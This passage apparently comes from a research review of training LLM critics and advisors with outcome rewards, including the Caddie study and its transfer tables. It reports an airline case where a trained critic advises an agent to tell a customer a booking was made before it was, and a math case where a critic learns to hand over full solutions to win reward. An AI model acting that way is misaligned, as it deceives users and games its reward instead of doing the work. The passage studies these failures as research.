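The headline figure for transfer, an average gain of 5.70 points, comes from another pair of tests in which Qwen2.5-7B gave the answers. The gain was 2.0 points on TheoremQA and 9.4 points on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. Critique-RL raised the SVAMP score from 80.3% to 89.7%, while the fine-tuned critic raised it only to 83.0%, so most of the gain on these easier problems came from reinforcement learning.

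### Useful feedback from an inaccurate critic

A critic can improve answers on average without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a critic might reject every answer and advise the answering model to check its work. The model might then correct 15% of its wrong answers and change 5% of its right answers to wrong ones.

| Questions | Right before, of 1,000 | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after |
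|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 200 | 120 | 10 | 310 |
| Easy | 800 | 30 | 40 | 790 |

This critic raises the score by 11 points on the hard questions, although its balanced F1 is zero. The same advice slightly lowers the score on the easy ones. A critic does well on a revision test if it causes more corrections than new errors, which depends partly on how many answers were wrong to begin with and how often the answering model follows bad advice.

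The critic's contribution is clear only if revision after a critique is compared with a second attempt by the answering model without one. This comparison has given mixed results. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) studied multi-step agents and found that critic-guided attempts gained substantially more than fresh attempts without a critic. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) studied translation and found that revision after feedback lowered the average quality score from 83.46 to 82.13, while a second pass without feedback raised it by 0.39.

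The model that receives the advice matters at least as much as the advice. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, varied the sizes of the critic and the revising model one at a time on writing tasks. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but the revisions were hardly any better on average. Given the same critiques, larger revising models followed the advice more closely and improved their answers more.

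Kim and colleagues therefore reward a critique only if it names a real weakness, the answering model acts on it, and that part of the answer improves. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way led to better writing than critics rewarded only for the final answer or only for the critique. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard that keeps a critique for training only if it is relevant and useful and the revised answer is correct. Both designs still require judging the critique itself, which the outcome reward was supposed to avoid.

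A judge's accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how well it trains other models. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares judges that give a rating with judges that answer true or false. Models trained with the rating judges performed better, although those judges weren't consistently more accurate. The paper links the advantage to the ratings' finer distinctions and greater stability.

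### Advisors trained on one task and tried on others

The best evidence that a critic's advice can transfer comes from *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, October 2026), which trained critics called Caddie to advise agents in the middle of a task. A Caddie critic writes a short analysis of the agent's progress and some advice, but gives no verdict. Its reward depends on whether the agent finally succeeds.

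The critic trained on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require an agent to combine two to four pieces of evidence. Training works as follows:

1. An agent based on Qwen3-4B starts searching for the answer, and the training program pauses it at a random step.
2. The critic, which also starts as a copy of Qwen3-4B, writes 16 different critiques of the work so far.
3. The agent continues from the same point once with each critique.
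4. Training makes the critiques that led to a correct answer more likely and the others less likely. The agent itself doesn't change.

One critic was trained with agents that searched 20 supplied passages, and another with agents that searched Wikipedia. On new MuSiQue questions with supplied passages, the first critic raised the agent's success rate from 21.6% to 46.9%, while the same Qwen3-4B critic without training raised it to only 23.3%. The second critic raised the success rate from 10.4% to 21.1% when the agent searched Wikipedia.

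The critics also helped other agents. With supplied passages, three larger models that weren't used in the training gained between 9.3 and 13.2 points. With Wikipedia, two gained only 0.8 points and the third gained 6.2.

Polezhaev and colleagues then tested both critics, without further training, on web-search questions from DeepDive and on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The table shows success rates.

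| Agent and task | No critic | Untrained critic | Caddie, supplied passages | Caddie, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, web search | 27.0% | 28.9% | 29.1% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, shop | 44.7% | 42.5% | 45.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, airline | 31.3% | 31.9% | 37.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, web search | 48.8% | 46.1% | 44.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, shop | 50.3% | 53.8% | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, airline | 74.4% | 74.4% | 75.6% | 78.1% |

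The Wikipedia-trained critic beat both the agent working alone and the untrained critic in all six rows. It led the untrained critic by 3.7 to 6.3 points, which must come from the training because both critics began as the same model. The change of task was substantial, since customer service has little in common with looking up facts. The tests used only 64 web-search questions, 40 shop tasks and 20 airline tasks, so several of the individual gains could be due to chance, though chance is less likely to explain all six.

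The other critic helped in five rows but lowered the larger agent's web-search score from 48.8% to 44.5%. On this task, the smaller agent often stops before it has enough evidence, while the larger one often keeps searching after it has found the answer. Advice to search further can therefore help the smaller agent but distract the larger one.

Two published examples show why invented details earn a critic less under this reward. In one, a customer wanted to return a damaged bicycle and have the refund go to the Mastercard used for the order. The untrained critic told the agent to refund a Visa card, and the system rejected the return. In the other, a web-search task, the agent had already found the right paper when the untrained critic raised a mismatch that didn't exist. The agent used the rest of its budget investigating and never gave a valid answer. Both critiques would have earned no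 reward if they had come up in training.

But a critique can earn the full reward even if part of it is false. In one airline task, the agent had found the cheapest route but not yet booked it. The trained critic advised it to tell the customer that the change had been made. The agent booked the flight anyway, and the task succeeded, so this critique would have earned the full reward.

Transfer was weaker when the agent had received more training. Polezhaev and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B directly on MuSiQue until its score with supplied passages levelled off at 49.7%. The existing critic then added only 2.0 points, while a new one trained with the improved agent added 13.9. Advice suited to an agent's old mistakes may help little once the agent has stopped making them. Similarly, judges trained on older models' answers lost accuracy on answers from newer models.

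Caddie's training also suits some tasks better than others. After a few hundred training steps on mathematics problems, where the critic has all the information it needs, it began writing out complete solutions for the agent to copy. A correct solution that the agent always copies earns the highest possible reward, so explaining what was wrong with the agent's own attempt couldn't earn the critic more. RefCritic and Critique-RL also trained on mathematics with a reward for the final answer, so their critics could have learned the same shortcut. Tang and colleagues excluded critiques that risked giving away the solution from RefCritic's initial training examples, but the reward used afterwards doesn't penalise a critic for supplying one.
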